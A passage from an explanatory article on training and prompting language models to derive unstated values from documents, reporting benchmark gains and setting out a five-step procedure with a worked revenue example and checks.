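Developers can also train models on questions that require several steps. *Omanic* includes 10,296 machine-generated training questions of the same kind as its test questions. After training on them, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6 percent on the four-option multiple-choice test, up from 25.7 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.6 percent, up from 40.0 percent.

Qwen's free answers barely improved, from 9.3 to 11.0 percent. Its original score with four options was no better than guessing, so much of its gain there may come from learning to handle the format. Llama's free answers improved more, from 11.8 to 19.4 percent, which is better evidence that training taught it something about the questions themselves.

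The training also improved performance on other tests, with an average gain of 7.4 points across six benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics, but these benchmarks don't measure whether a model can combine facts from a collection of documents. An analysis in the same paper suggests that Qwen learned to use earlier results instead of simply learning more facts. The trained model's uncertainty fell as it received more of the correct earlier answers, whereas the untrained model's rose. However, training can make a model more confident in general without making it more accurate.

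*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives a recipe for training data much closer to the revenue question. Its developers gather 3 to 24 documents into a set of roughly 70,000 to 384,000 tokens, and a program selects evidence passages from the documents. A large reasoning model then writes a question that needs every selected passage. The model is instructed to favour answers that a reader has to derive over ones that can be looked up. A later stage checks that the answer is correct and that the question needs several documents.

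This training targets the right skill, but two precautions seem sensible. The training set should include questions that can't be answered, or a model may learn to derive figures from insufficient evidence. The test set should use different types of derivation as well as different companies. The small models that Karmim and colleagues trained improved only on people they had read about in combined form. A model could similarly learn to work back from percentage growth to an earlier figure without learning to subtract a nine-month figure from a full-year one. It is also unclear whether changes to the network, such as looping its layers, would help with these derivations, because researchers have so far tested them mostly on names.

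### A procedure for unstated values

The cheapest remedies need no training and no new search system. A developer can combine several of them in one set of instructions:

1. List every value that the question needs, with its subject, measure, period and unit.
2. For each value, look for a passage that states it for exactly that subject and period. If there is one, quote it and mark the value "stated".
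3. If there is none, look for other figures that determine the value, such as a later figure and the change since the period in question. Quote them, write out the formula, calculate the value and mark it "derived".
4. Check each derived value by applying the stated change to it. The result should match the figure in the text, allowing for rounding.
5. Answer the question using only the marked values. If a value is neither stated nor derivable, name it and say that the documents don't provide it.

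For the revenue question, the result should look like this:

| Value needed | Status | Evidence | Calculation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's revenue in 2024 | Derived | Document A: 120 million in 2025, up 20 percent | 120 / 1.2 = 100 million | 100 × 1.2 = 120 |
| Y's revenue in 2024 | Stated | Document B: 98 million | – | – |
| X's revenue minus Y's | Derived | The two values above | 100 - 98 = 2 million | 98 + 2 = 100 |

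The first two steps address the mistake that leads to 22 million. Before it calculates anything, the model has to write down that it needs a figure for 2024, and the only figure it can quote for X is for 2025. The check addresses the mistake that leads to -2 million, because a 2024 figure of 96 million fails the check.

The same check works for rankings. If a company ranked 2nd in 2025, up one place from 2024, it must have ranked 3rd in 2024, and climbing one place from 3rd leads to 2nd. A model that counts in the wrong direction gets 1st, which fails the check because no company can climb from 1st to 2nd.

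Checks on inferred values should allow for rounding. If revenue is 187 million, up 7 percent, the earlier figure is about 174.8 million. A model might reasonably give it as 175 million, since 175 × 1.07 = 187.25, which rounds to 187.

The check has one serious weakness, which is that a model that misreads "20 percent" as "20 million" will probably misread it again when it checks, and 100 + 20 = 120 looks fine. A separate call to the model, given only the quoted sentence and the derived value, is a better way to check. That task should also be easier than the original one, as it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the tests by Deb and colleagues.

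Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but how well the whole list works is an open question. A developer can find out by testing it on questions where the documents state the value, and on the same questions where the documents give only the change. If the list works, accuracy should rise mainly on the second kind, and the model should still refuse when the documents lack the information needed to infer the value. The fifth step is useful even then. If the reply names "X's revenue in 2024" as the missing value, the search system can use that to decide what to look for next, starting with the 2025 figure and the growth in 2025.
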